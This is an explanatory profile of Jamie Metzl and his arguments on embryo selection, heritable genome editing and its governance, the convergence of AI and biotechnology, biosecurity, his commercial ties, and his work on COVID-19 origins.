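# Jamie Metzl on genetic engineering, biotechnology and AI, and how to govern them

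## Who Jamie Metzl is and what he writes about

Jamie Metzl is an American writer, speaker and former government official who writes about how genetics, biotechnology and artificial intelligence will affect human life. His central claim is that people can now engineer both intelligence and living things, and that the outcome will depend more on values and governance than on the technology. He uses the word "superconvergence", also the title of his 2024 book, to describe how advances in the three fields speed one another up.

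Metzl's wording barely changes between appearances. In the Pell Center's *Jamie Metzl on his new book "Superconvergence"* (2025), the notes to a broadcast interview, he speaks of humanity's "increasing ability to engineer novel intelligence and re-engineer life" and calls responsible use the big question. In *The Eleventh Commandment*, an episode of the podcast Keen On, he calls the technologies "morally agnostic" and says "the determinant is us".

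Metzl uses "governance" to mean much more than law. In Hachette Book Group's *Q&A with Superconvergence author Jamie Metzl*, the word covers what communities and institutions do "at every level", and individuals have a part in it too. This broad meaning makes his claim easy to accept but hard to test, since almost any good or bad outcome would fit it. There is little to dispute until someone names particular rules and institutions.

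The claim is also in tension with something else Metzl says in the same interview. He compares AI to a child that its human parents "will not be able to fully control" as it grows up. If he is right, human choices are not the only thing that determines the outcome. He replies that most children turn out to be generally good people, but the analogy gives no reason to expect the same of an AI system.

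### From Cambodia to genetics

Metzl came to biology from human rights and foreign policy. From 1991 to 1993 he was a human rights officer with the UN Transitional Authority in Cambodia, which organised the country's elections after years of civil war, and he helped set up a nationwide unit for investigating abuses. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Jamie Metzl* and Partnership for Secure America's *Jamie Metzl* both give those dates. The *Jamie Metzl* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, which mirrors Metzl's Wikipedia entry, gives 2001 to 2003, but that cannot be right because the UN mission had closed years earlier and Metzl was by then working for the US Senate.

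Metzl wrote about institutions that respond too late to danger well before he wrote about genes. His Oxford doctorate in Southeast Asian history dealt with other countries' failure to prevent the Cambodian genocide. He then took a law degree at Harvard, and as a student there he published articles on how information campaigns might have helped prevent the genocide in Rwanda.

From 1997 to 1999 Metzl served on the National Security Council, the US president's foreign policy staff, as director for multilateral and humanitarian affairs. There he drafted a presidential directive on how the government should coordinate the information it puts out abroad. He advised the State Department on the same work from 1999 to 2001, then was deputy staff director of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee until 2003. He ran unsuccessfully for Congress in 2004, then spent six years as executive vice president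 of the Asia Society, a non-profit organisation in New York.

Metzl traces his interest in genetics to Richard Clarke, his boss at the National Security Council, who had warned about al-Qaeda before the attacks of September 2001. In a passage of *Hacking Darwin* that The Saturday Evening Post printed in 2020, he recalls Clarke's maxim that when everyone in Washington is looking at one thing, they are missing something more important. Metzl decided that they were missing the revolution in genetics and biotechnology. When he retold the story to The Creative Penn (2025), a podcast for writers, he included AI, which the earlier version does not mention, among the things he saw coming in the 1990s.

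Metzl began by writing articles for national security readers, and in 2008 he testified at a House hearing on genetics and other technologies for modifying humans. The response disappointed him, so he tried fiction. He told The Creative Penn that while touring with his novels, he found that audiences could follow the science once he explained it in his own way, and that this led him to write a non-fiction book about it. In 2019 the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) appointed him to an expert committee on human genome editing.

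Metzl trained in history and law, and his professional experience is in policy. He is not a laboratory scientist or an AI researcher. He told The Creative Penn that he is "entirely self-taught" in science and took his last biology course in the 11th grade. He gave the same warning to some 300 scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government research centre, and asked them to raise a hand if he got something wrong. He works by reading many scientific papers, asking what they mean now and extrapolating.

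Metzl defends this by arguing that in a fast-moving field, a doctorate from thirty years ago counts for less than a disciplined way of continuing to learn. He is partly right, but a working specialist also knows which published results other laboratories have failed to repeat, and that is hard to learn from reading. Metzl often speaks from experience about how governments and UN bodies behave, whereas his claims about what an editing tool or an AI model can do are only as reliable as the research he draws on.

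The method has gone badly wrong at least once. For the hardback of *Superconvergence*, Metzl put web addresses in his notes and hired an assistant to turn them into full citations. The assistant used an early version of ChatGPT, which invented about half of the footnotes. Metzl thought the result looked perfect and only later realised what had happened. He told The Creative Penn that fixing the notes took ten times longer than the original job should have. To his credit, he volunteered the story, and it concerns the references, not the argument. Still, anyone following up a claim in the first edition should go to the original research.

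### The books

Before his works on technology, Metzl wrote two books that belong to his first career. One is a 1996 study of Western responses to human rights abuses in Cambodia, which grew out of his doctorate. The other is *The Depths of the Sea* (2004), a novel about the same period.

- *Genesis Code* (2014) is a near-future thriller in which human genetic engineering becomes a prize in the rivalry between great powers.
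- *Eternal Sonata* (2016) is a thriller about life extension. As Jamie Metzl's website outlines the plot, a scientist finds a kind of fountain of youth in stem cells and the DNA of a rare jellyfish, and after his murder companies and spy agencies race to control it.
- *Hacking Darwin* (2019) is his non-fiction book on how people will come to choose, and later to alter, the genes of their children. It includes a call for what Smithsonian magazine quotes as a "species-wide dialogue".
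- *Superconvergence* (2024, with a revised paperback in October 2025) widens the subject from human reproduction to medicine, farming, industry and energy, and gives AI a central place.
- *The AI Ten Commandments* (April 2026) sets out a moral code drawn from many religious and philosophical traditions, with OpenAI's language model GPT-5 as named co-author.
- *Virtuosa*, a novel about art, love and artificial intelligence, was open for pre-order in late 2026. Metzl was still calling it *Virtuoso* in 2025, when he described one of its characters, a robot that plays the piano.

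His subject widened partly through public speaking, which is now a large part of his work. He speaks without notes, and he told The Creative Penn that in his lectures on human genetics he kept drifting towards a bigger story about engineering life in general.

### The genetic terms

A genome is an organism's complete set of DNA, which can be pictured as a very long text written in four chemical letters. Genome sequencing means reading those letters in order. Once a laboratory has the sequence, other people can work from it. After Chinese scientists published the sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020, Moderna designed the sequence for its vaccine in two days. *Gaining Exposure to the BioRevolution Megatrend* (Schwartz and Marciscano, 2021) uses this example to show what fast sequencing makes possible.

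Genome editing changes chosen stretches of DNA in living cells. The usual tool is CRISPR, which in its best-known form combines a short guide molecule with a protein called Cas9. The guide matches the stretch that the scientist wants to change and leads Cas9 to it. Cas9 cuts the DNA, and the cell repairs the break. The repair often garbles a few letters, which is enough to switch a gene off. If the scientist also supplies a template, the cell may copy new DNA from it into the gap. For instance, a plant breeder whose tomatoes soften too early could aim the guide at a gene involved in softening and disable it. Older editing tools could do similar things, but CRISPR is faster, cheaper and more precise. It can also cut in the wrong place, which is a much more serious problem in people than in plants.

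Whether a genetic edit can be inherited depends on which cells are edited. Somatic editing changes cells in a living person, and the change is not passed on. To treat sickle cell disease, an inherited disorder that deforms red blood cells, doctors can remove a patient's blood-forming cells, edit them and put them back. The patient may recover, but any children will still inherit the patient's original gene. According to Manila Bulletin's *WHO details steps to ensure human gene editing is safe, ethical* (2021), the WHO committee worked through several scenarios, including a trial of somatic editing for this disease in West Africa.

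Heritable editing changes eggs, sperm or embryos, so that every cell of the resulting child carries the edit and later generations can inherit it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had helped to make the first babies with such edits. The WHO's overview *Human genome editing* notes that heritable editing generally raises greater ethical concern than somatic editing. Unlike a patient who agrees to somatic treatment and bears its risks, the descendants of an edited embryo have no say.

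Embryo selection starts with IVF, in which doctors fertilise eggs outside the body and a couple may end up with as many as ten embryos, as Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains. A laboratory tests each embryo's DNA, and the couple and their doctor choose which one to implant, without editing any of them. If both parents carry one faulty copy of the gene behind cystic fibrosis, a serious lung disease, each embryo has a one-in-four chance of inheriting two faulty copies and with them the disease. On average, two out of eight embryos will be affected, and the couple can choose among the rest. Selection is limited to combinations of the parents' own genes, whereas editing can add something that neither parent has.

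Cystic fibrosis is an easy case because a single gene decides it. Diabetes, heart disease and height depend on a great many small differences, and for these researchers use a polygenic score. It adds up the effects of hundreds, thousands or even millions of single-letter differences, as Nature describes it. In its simplest form the score is a weighted sum:

S = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Here x is the number of copies of a variant that someone carries (0, 1 or 2), and b is the weight that researchers assign to that variant after comparing the DNA of large numbers of people with and without the disease. If three variants have weights of 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1, an embryo with two copies of the first, one of the second and none of the third scores 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. A sibling embryo with one, none and two copies scores 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, and so has the lower predicted risk. The score predicts only a probability,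 so the second embryo could still grow into the sibling who falls ill.

### Commercial ties

Metzl also does business in the fields he writes about. The Free Press called him "a biotechnology investor" in an April 2026 author's note. According to Network 20/20, he has been chief strategy officer of a biotechnology company. From 2014 he was a partner in Cranemere, a private equity firm.

His most visible tie is to the WisdomTree BioRevolution Fund, an exchange-traded fund that holds shares in companies applying genetics and biotechnology. Metzl writes on his site that he "helped establish" the fund and serves as its Special Strategist. WisdomTree (2021), the asset manager that runs it, announced at the launch in June 2021 that it had used his data to build the underlying index. Schwartz and Marciscano, who worked for WisdomTree, described him to investors as a consultant and listed his seat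 on the WHO committee among his credentials. The committee had not yet published its final report, so his current role in public health policy was helping to sell a financial product. Schwartz in turn praises Metzl's book *Superconvergence* on the website of its publisher, Hachette Book Group, calling the convergence "an almost limitless investment opportunity".

Stock Analysis, in *WisdomTree BioRevolution Fund (WDNA)*, put the fund's assets at $5.18 million on 30 October 2026. Its annual charge of 0.45 per cent brings in about $23,000 a year on those assets, before any split. So small a sum is a weak reason to suspect that money drives Metzl's optimism, but the fund does show that he has a public stake in the thesis that biology will transform the economy.

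Metzl's seat on the advisory board of Genomic Prediction bears more directly on his arguments. The American company tests IVF embryos and gives prospective parents polygenic scores for diseases, and in 2021 it announced the first baby born after this kind of selection. Its co-founder, the physicist Steve Hsu, has talked of going well beyond disease. Martschenko and Trejo (2026), in *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*, quote him on the appeal of a test that would let parents have a child with three times the chance of getting into MIT, and argue that the technology badly needs regulation.

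In *Hacking Darwin*, Metzl predicts that parents will select embryos for higher IQ as well as for health, and that governments and insurers will want them to use IVF to avoid the cost of genetic disease. If he is right, Genomic Prediction, which he advises, will have many more customers. He lists the advisory role on his website. It doesn't make his forecast wrong, but it is a good reason to check what he says about embryo selection against work by people with no connection to the companies selling it.

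## How human genetic engineering would spread, and the WHO committee on genome editing

In *Hacking Darwin*, Metzl predicts that human genetic engineering will spread in steps, each making the next more likely. IVF and cheap sequencing will make embryo selection ordinary. Laboratories will learn to grow eggs from other cells, giving parents far more embryos to choose from, and editing will follow. Once some parents and countries use these methods, others will be at a disadvantage if they don't. Metzl therefore expects bans to fail and argues that societies need rules for how the methods are used.

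### From the IVF clinic to the edited embryo

Metzl starts from the tests clinics could already run on embryos in 2019, for single-gene disorders, chromosomal faults and a few traits such as eye colour. He told Smithsonian magazine that within ten years, as researchers matched more people's DNA to their life histories, parents would also see predictions for heart disease, height and the genetic part of IQ. His forecast of what would be on sale has held up well. *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*, a review of the field, notes that IVF patients in some countries can already buy polygenic screening, and according to The New Atlantis' *The AI Genetics Revolution Is Coming*, the company Heliospect Genomics has offered to screen embryos for intelligence.

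The forecast also depends on fertile couples choosing IVF. IVF accounted for only 2.6 per cent of US births in 2023, or about 96,000 babies, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026). Metzl expects conception in a laboratory to be normal in advanced countries by the 2060s. By then, he thinks, people will see conception through sex as natural but unnecessarily risky, much as they now see leaving a child unvaccinated.

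Metzl cites prenatal testing as evidence of what parents do with genetic information. In some northern European countries nearly everyone who receives a diagnosis of Down syndrome ends the pregnancy, and in the United States about two-thirds do. But these people are already expecting a child when they get the diagnosis, so their choices are weak evidence of whether a healthy couple would go through egg retrieval for a slightly better score. In the survey *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening*, 81 per cent of some 1,400 respondents approved of screening embryos for cancer risk and 77 per cent for Alzheimer's disease. Far fewer approved of screening for traits such as height or intelligence, which Metzl's later steps depend on.

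The supply of eggs limits selection today, since a clinic usually collects ten to twenty in one cycle and only a few become embryos fit to implant. In 2019, Metzl predicted that laboratories would remove this limit between 2039 and 2049 by making eggs from adult stem cells. The technique, in vitro gametogenesis, has already produced healthy mice. The New Atlantis considers it a more likely route to designer babies than editing, because parents could choose from a huge number of embryos without altering their DNA.

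Metzl expects a small number of precise edits to embryos before 2050, with tools better than today's CRISPR. Undark describes a recent study of prime editing, a method that rewrites DNA without cutting through both strands, which reduced unwanted insertions and deletions to fewer than one in every 500 edits. That study used somatic cells, though, not embryos. In an embryo, CRISPR may edit some cells and miss others, or edit them in different ways, which leaves a mosaic. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, and those may look perfect while others carry a damaging mistake.

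Very few couples need editing to have a healthy child, because most can select an unaffected embryo. Selection fails when every embryo will inherit the disease, such as when both parents have two faulty copies of the same gene. A 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, cited by Undark, estimated that there are fewer than a dozen such births a year in the US. An international commission of scientific academies estimated in 2020 that up to 200 couples in India would be certain to pass on the blood disorder beta thalassaemia, and that thousands in sub-Saharan Africa might be in the same position with sickle cell disease.

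So medical need alone won't make editing common. In The Economist's *A book excerpt and interview with Jamie Metzl*, Metzl says health care is "only a station along the way". Some of the technology's promoters agree. Undark reports that Max Berry, co-founder of Nucleostream, told a meeting in Berkeley in 2025 that there was no real benefit in editing embryos to prevent disease, and that most people in the room wanted smarter babies. But intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects, so a handful of edits would barely change it.

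Metzl supports his claim that competition will then drive adoption mainly by pointing to people's motives. Parents want advantages for their children, and countries don't want to fall behind. He told The Economist that some people will see the first users as early adopters, like the first buyers of smartphones, and others will call them usurpers. His argument assumes that the advantage is real and large enough for others to notice.

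### How much selection can deliver

The size of the advantage from selection can be estimated. Suppose a couple implants whichever embryo has the highest score for IQ. Its expected advantage over their average embryo is roughly:

gain = E[max of n] × SD × √(R²/2)

E[max of n] is how far, on average, the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the mean, in standard deviations. It is 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for a hundred. SD is the standard deviation of the trait in the population, which for IQ is 15 points. R² is the share of the variation between people that the score predicts. The formula halves R² because siblings get their genes from the same two parents, so the variance of their scores is about half that of the whole population.

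With an R² of 0.05, choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos adds 1.54 × 15 × 0.158, or about 3.6 points. The table also shows the gain for a much better score, with an R² of 0.20.

| Embryos | Gain if R² = 0.05 | Gain if R² = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 points | 7.3 points |
| 15 | 4.1 points | 8.2 points |
| 100 | 5.9 points | 11.9 points |
| 10,000 | 9.1 points | 18.3 points |

Metzl compared 15 embryos with 10,000 and told Smithsonian that the larger number gives parents "a lot of optionality". At an R² of 0.05, having more than 600 times as many embryos adds five IQ points. Better prediction helps more, since quadrupling R² doubles the gain for any number of embryos. Egg-making alone would therefore disappoint, but combined with a much better score it could yield 18 points. A gap of that size between families who could pay and families who couldn't would matter a great deal.

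Published estimates of the gain from screening embryos in present-day IVF are small. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani and colleagues (2019) estimated an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points or 2.5 centimetres of height, with a wide range around both. They also studied large families with adult children, and in most of them the child with the highest genetic score for height was not the tallest.

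Even these estimates may be too high for IQ, because a score can pick up the effects of growing up with educated or wealthy parents as well as the effects of a child's own genes. A couple's embryos all have the same parents, so that part of the prediction doesn't help choose between them. Okbay and colleagues (2022) studied educational attainment in about three million people and found that the direct effect of a person's own genes accounted for roughly half of the score's association with schooling. If the same holds for an IQ score tested on unrelated people, the 3.6 points from ten embryos fall to 1.8.

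For disease, the benefit of screening embryos depends on how parents choose among them. Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues (2021), in *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy*, calculated that excluding only the embryos with very high risk scores achieves little, but implanting the one with the lowest score can substantially reduce the relative risk of a single disease. *What's the use?*, a commentary on that work by Fletcher, Wu and Lu (2021), still concluded that selecting against traits that depend on many genes has few benefits. A large relative reduction in the risk of a rare disease may also be small in absolute terms. For example, halving a risk of one per cent spares one child in 200.

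The scores also work best for people who resemble those in the original research, as *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* explains. Metzl concedes this and told Smithsonian that the data are "predominately white". His forecast of what parents will buy has so far proved more reliable than the screening itself, which, according to the review *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, professional societies have warned isn't ready for clinical use.

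### Inequality, eugenics and disability

The physicist Marcelo Gleiser accepted most of Metzl's forecast when he reviewed the book for NPR, the US public radio network. In the review, *'Hacking Darwin' Explores Genetic Engineering* (Michigan Public, 2019), he called the case "firmly grounded" in what could happen within about a decade. But he doubted the remedy. He argued that the rich would get the technology first and that humanity would split into enhanced and unenhanced people. He could not see governments agreeing on fair rules when they already disagree about modified crops and stem-cell therapies, or a political leader turning down a military advantage. He hoped that Metzl's appeal to "our best values" was not "hopelessly naïve".

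Metzl partly addresses the problem of inequality. He told The Economist that some liberal societies may offer everyone a basic level of assisted reproduction and genetic services, partly to avoid paying for lifelong care for preventable diseases. A national health service could do that, but this wouldn't help people in countries that can't afford such services, and richer parents could still buy more than the basic package.

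In the excerpt that The Economist printed, Metzl recounts how eugenics led US states to sterilise about 60,000 people without their consent in the first half of the twentieth century, and how Nazi Germany sterilised some 400,000 and then moved on to murder. He admits that the parallels with embryo selection are "not insignificant", because in both cases people use an immature science and culturally biased judgements to make irrevocable decisions about which lives are worth living. Still, he argues that past abuses shouldn't be a "death sentence" for a technology that could spare children from disease.

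Metzl's own forecast weakens the usual defence of the new practice, which is that the state forced the old eugenics on people, while parents now choose for themselves. If those who abstain fall behind in competition with others, and insurers and governments favour IVF as he predicts in *Hacking Darwin*, parents may be legally free to refuse and still feel that they can't.

Parents of children with Down syndrome have asked Metzl whether he thinks something is wrong with their children. He answers that everyone who exists has an equal right to thrive and deserves love and support, and that choosing among embryos is a different matter. This answers the charge that he devalues living people, but not the worry that people with a condition will find less support and understanding as fewer children are born with it. Metzl does see a danger in too much uniformity, and calls diversity through random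 mutation the "sole survival strategy of our species". In February 2026 he told an audience in the Cayman Islands that an "overly narrow definition" of normal could do people real harm, as Cayman Compass' *‘COVID-19 whistleblower’ advocates for* (2026) reports. But thousands of couples, each making a reasonable choice, could reduce that diversity without anyone defining "normal".

### He Jiankui and the WHO committee

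In November 2018 He Jiankui told a scientific summit in Hong Kong that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, Lulu and Nana. He had tried to disable a gene so that their cells would resist HIV. The girls had no disease to treat. In the couples he recruited, the man had HIV, and according to the WHO committee's later report, washing the sperm would have been a reasonable alternative. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui and two others of practising medicine without a licence, because China had no specific law against what he had done, though it has since passed one.

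Metzl called He Jiankui's experiment "extremely unethical". Metzl told Smithsonian that He Jiankui had worked in secret, obtained badly flawed consent from the parents and applied to the ethics board of a hospital in which he was an investor. Metzl also said that without He Jiankui, the world would have been discussing a better first case two to five years later, probably the editing of an embryo that was otherwise certain to develop a deadly single-gene disease. Nobody has announced such a case, but the outcry over He Jiankui's experiment may have caused the delay.

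The WHO set up its expert committee in December 2018, weeks after He Jiankui's announcement. It had 18 members, including Metzl, and was chaired by Margaret Hamburg, a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the South African judge Edwin Cameron. The committee advised on governance, while a separate international commission dealt with safety and effectiveness.

At its first meeting, in Geneva on 18 and 19 March 2019, the committee agreed that it would be "irresponsible at this time for anyone to proceed" with clinical uses of heritable editing. It also called for a public registry of human genome editing research. It did not endorse the moratorium that a group of prominent researchers had proposed in *Nature* the week before. Hamburg told reporters that "a vague moratorium" was not the answer (Cohen, 2019, *WHO panel proposes new global registry for all CRISPR human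 experiments*). The practical difference was small, since the WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, accepted the committee's advice in July. In WHO's *Statement on governance and oversight of human genome editing* (2019), he urged regulators everywhere to allow no further work in the area until its implications had been properly considered.

The Russian geneticist Denis Rebrikov announced that he would edit embryos to protect children from their mothers' HIV. When he found no volunteers, he suggested editing embryos to prevent deafness, blindness or dwarfism instead. In October 2019, within months of the Director-General's appeal, Russia's health ministry declared such work premature and refused to approve it. The WHO committee counts this as a success for the appeal, but the ministry might have refused anyway, since it could also rely on its own 2012 decree.

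The committee published its governance framework and its recommendations in July 2021. The framework relies mostly on questions for officials to ask themselves. If their country forbids heritable editing, they are to ask what the penalties are, how anyone will find out about violations, and whether a doctor can go abroad to do it. If their country allows it, they are to ask who will follow the health of the children, and perhaps of their children. The framework then covers twelve kinds of oversight tool, including legislation, court rulings, conditions on research funding, licences for clinics, patents and the policies of scientific journals. The committee took no position on enhancement beyond asking for an inclusive and transparent public debate.

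The recommendations are more specific:

- The WHO had already opened a registry of clinical trials in August 2019, and it covered somatic editing. The committee wanted an ethics board to approve each trial before it went on the list, because stem-cell clinics had used similar registries to make worthless treatments look legitimate. It also proposed a separate registry for laboratory research on embryos.
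- People who suspect illegal, unethical or unsafe work should be able to report it in confidence, with a clear procedure for investigation and protection against retaliation. The WHO would receive the reports at first and pass them to whoever could act.
- Editing research should take place only in countries with relevant rules and oversight. The committee wanted to stop "ethics dumping", in which researchers move a project abroad to escape the standards at home.
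- Patent holders should consider refusing licences for unethical uses. The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts that holds important CRISPR patents, already refuses to license them for clinical use in heritable editing.

The committee's recommendations aren't binding. It could only advise the Director-General, who decided what to do with the advice, and the WHO can't dictate policy to its member states. The committee wrote that it "encourages but cannot mandate" a coordinated global approach. It considered a permanent international body but found that every model would cost far more than anyone was then spending on the problem.

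Speaking for himself, Metzl has said that heritable editing is inevitable and that bans need police-state methods. The committee's reports include neither claim. In its framework, the committee expects heritable editing to remain "a much more limited activity" than somatic editing in the coming years. According to Health Policy Watch, Robin Lovell-Badge, a geneticist on the committee, said at the launch that there was a long way to go before the techniques were usable, "if ever".

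The framework also contains evidence against Metzl's claim that bans fail. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention, which 29 countries have ratified, prohibits changing the genome of a person's descendants. In the United States, a spending-bill clause that Congress renews each year stops the FDA from reviewing applications for trials of heritable editing. Since no trial can begin without the FDA's permission, this amounts to a ban, and enforcing it has not required a police state. But so far few people have wanted edited embryos, and hardly anyone could have supplied them. Metzl is thinking of a time when the procedure works and millions of parents want it, and no ban has yet been tested against that kind of demand.

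### New companies and calls for a moratorium

In 2025 three American start-ups, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, were known to be interested in editing embryos to be used in pregnancies. Palmgren (2025), in *Start-ups reignite debate over CRISPR embryo editing*, notes that neither Manhattan Genomics nor Preventive had disclosed which diseases it would target. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies* cites a Bloomberg report that Bootstrap Bio was considering trials in Honduras, where it might avoid US regulations. The WHO committee had warned about this kind of move four years earlier.

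Two of the three soon closed. Bootstrap Bio stopped work in late 2025, and Manhattan Genomics shut in March 2026 after what its co-founder Cathy Tie called "co-founder conflict". Tie then started Origin Genomics in New York. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that the company is testing its technology on cells and trying to show that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks.

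A preprint from Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University describes base editing, which changes single DNA letters, in human embryos. In June 2026 the stem-cell biologist Paul Knoepfler responded with *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* (Knoepfler, 2026), in which he called the work exciting and argued for a temporary moratorium on heritable editing. Egli's group had earlier reported on the same method together with Genomic Prediction, which Metzl advises.

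Three organisations from the cell and gene therapy field, including the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT), had already called for a ten-year moratorium in May 2025. They repeated the call that November in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), which asks regulators, funders and journals to deny recognition to anyone who works outside established rules. The organisations have their own interest in a moratorium, since they represent somatic gene therapy and fear that a scandal over edited babies would damage public trust in it.

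The two statements also leave it unclear when the moratorium would end. The May statement gives it ten years. The November statement would bar heritable editing until there is robust governance, a compelling medical need and proof of safety over several generations, and it calls for years of primate data first. The WHO framework had warned in 2021 that a moratorium needs either an expiry date or clear milestones, because otherwise nobody knows who has the authority to lift it.

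Metzl also thinks it is too early to edit embryos at scale. In December 2025 he discussed why society isn't ready on the podcast Eye on A.I. (2025), in a conversation that covered the CRISPR babies, the complexity of biology, the hubris of technology companies, and the need for governance and social norms to develop along with the science. His caution is compatible with his 2019 forecast, which allowed until 2050 for even a small number of precise edits.

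## How AI and biotechnology add to each other's risks

In *Superconvergence*, Metzl describes a feedback loop between AI and biotechnology. Sequencing machines and other instruments produce more biological data than people can read. AI finds patterns in the data, such as which stretches of DNA are associated with which traits. Scientists use these patterns to decide what to edit, so organisms become easier to engineer. Each experiment then yields better tools and new data that developers can use to train the next AI models. In Hachette Book Group's interview, he says of technology in general that "all technologies are converging in ways that continually accelerate progress".

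AI clearly helps biologists, but there is less support for the claim that biology advances AI in return. Biological data mostly improve models of biology, while general-purpose systems such as GPT-5 owe their progress mainly to chips, money, software and huge amounts of text. If the influence runs mostly one way, AI can still make biology much faster and more dangerous, but the two fields won't keep speeding each other up as the word "superconvergence" suggests.

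Metzl expects large benefits. On The Jordan Harbinger Show, an interview podcast, in spring 2026, he gave the example of a patient whose whole genome has been sequenced. No one expects a doctor to find the problem by reading the full sequence. An AI system can compare it with other patients' genomes and medical histories and suggest a treatment, which a cancer specialist then weighs with the patient. AI also helps make new medicines. Lynch (2026), in *How AI is Transforming Scientific Discovery While Keeping Humans at the Center*, lists designing new antibodies among AI's current uses.

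Metzl expects gene editing to produce crops that need less water and fertiliser and survive a harsher climate. A wheat breeder could use AI to compare plants that lived through a drought with plants that died, edit the genes that seem to matter, and feed the results of field trials back into the model. Metzl argues that people should fear edited crops less than the loss of wild land to traditional farming. That comparison isn't quite right, because Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) finds that both breeding and editing continue to advance, so an edited crop has to beat the best conventionally bred one. Metzl says that such products will succeed only if they are better, cheaper and safer than the alternatives, and that more work is needed.

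Kirkus Reviews (2024) called Metzl's book important and praised its account of AI as an "analytical engine of unprecedented power", but warned that it is easy to get "swept away by the promise" of these technologies. The reviewer doubted the politics more than the science, pointing out how hard it would be to create the international agency Metzl wants; the science needs testing as well.

### The enzyme search

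In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a result that looks like an example of Metzl's loop. About 950 agents, copies of its model Claude working largely by themselves, had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. CRISPR itself came from bacteria, so a similar natural system could in principle become another editing tool.

A team in Copenhagen had been working on something similar. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the university there, told CNN in October that the result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had told The New York Times in September that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team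 cannot see them.

The dispute affects Metzl's argument as well as who gets the credit. If people who knew roughly where to look steered the agents, the 21-hour figure leaves out much of the work. Even so, few research groups could search that much DNA in a day without AI. The laboratory work did not speed up in the same way, and the loop can run only as fast as its slowest step. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzyme system does, so the search had produced a promising candidate but not yet a tool.

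### Misuse, escaped genes and consumer tests

Metzl worries about people who would use the new tools "to wreak havoc and defeat adversaries", but he thinks well-meaning people who cause harm by accident are a harder problem. Rules can forbid deliberate harm, but the people who might cause it by accident include careful scientists doing useful work.

On deliberate misuse, Metzl argues that dangerous skills spread as tools become cheaper and easier to use. AI could speed this up by explaining to a beginner what once took years of training. To test this idea, Hong and colleagues (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, February 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models from mid-2025 or only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, against nearly 7 per cent of the internet group,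 which is not a significant difference. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. It still suggests that in 2025 good explanations could not replace laboratory practice.

In September 2026 Anthropic nevertheless decided to treat its newer model Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological risk, which concerns known kinds of weapons. The higher threshold concerns novel ones. The decision is compatible with the trial. Hong and colleagues tested models that were more than a year older, and only with 153 beginners, whereas a newer model might help someone who already has some training. They also measured what people managed to do, but a developer has to decide on safeguards before it knows that, and may reasonably act on a risk it can't rule out.

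Engineered organisms can also have unintended effects. In 2004 Lidia Watrud and colleagues reported that pollen had carried genes from a field of herbicide-resistant grass in Oregon to plants as far as 21 kilometres away. The grass did no great harm, but an engineered plant that has crossed with its wild relatives keeps reproducing, so it can't be recalled like a faulty car. Better prediction by AI would reduce the number of surprises in each product, but it would also let companies design and release many more products, so the total number of surprises could still rise.

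Consumer genetics companies can harm their customers by selling a weak prediction as though it were a diagnosis, or by failing to protect their data. Hackers obtained information about some 6.9 million customers of the testing company 23andMe in 2023, and the company filed for bankruptcy in 2025. Customers cannot change their DNA as they would a stolen password, and it also reveals things about relatives who never took a test. AI makes old data more sensitive because a better model can later draw conclusions from it that nobody could draw when the customer agreed to the test. Metzl's concern about poorly regulated testing also applies to the embryo scores sold by Genomic Prediction, the company he advises.

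### The origin of COVID-19

Metzl's main example of a laboratory accident is the possible lab leak behind the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2020 he began to collect evidence on a website and to argue in articles that the pandemic might have started with research in Wuhan, while many scientists were dismissing the idea as a conspiracy theory. In 2021, while still on the WHO's genome-editing committee, he helped to organise a series of open letters from scientists and other experts. In the first, in March, they argued that the WHO's joint study with China lacked the independence and access needed for a full investigation. The study team concluded in its report later that month that a laboratory accident was "extremely unlikely", but Tedros, the WHO's Director-General, responded that the possibility needed further investigation.

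In March 2023 Metzl told the House subcommittee on the pandemic that there was no smoking gun, but the circumstantial evidence suggested a gun "warm to the touch". The next year he served on a commission set up by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The commission concluded that the pandemic had probably begun with a research-related accident, and put the cost to the United States at about $18 trillion. Metzl describes himself on his website as a lifelong Democrat, so party loyalty doesn't explain his position. But the commission's purpose was to hold China accountable, and it did not produce new evidence from inside a Wuhan laboratory.

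His website also repeats the description of him as "the original COVID-19 whistleblower". A whistleblower normally reveals inside information, but Metzl had none. He worked from public documents and other people's research, so anyone can check his argument.

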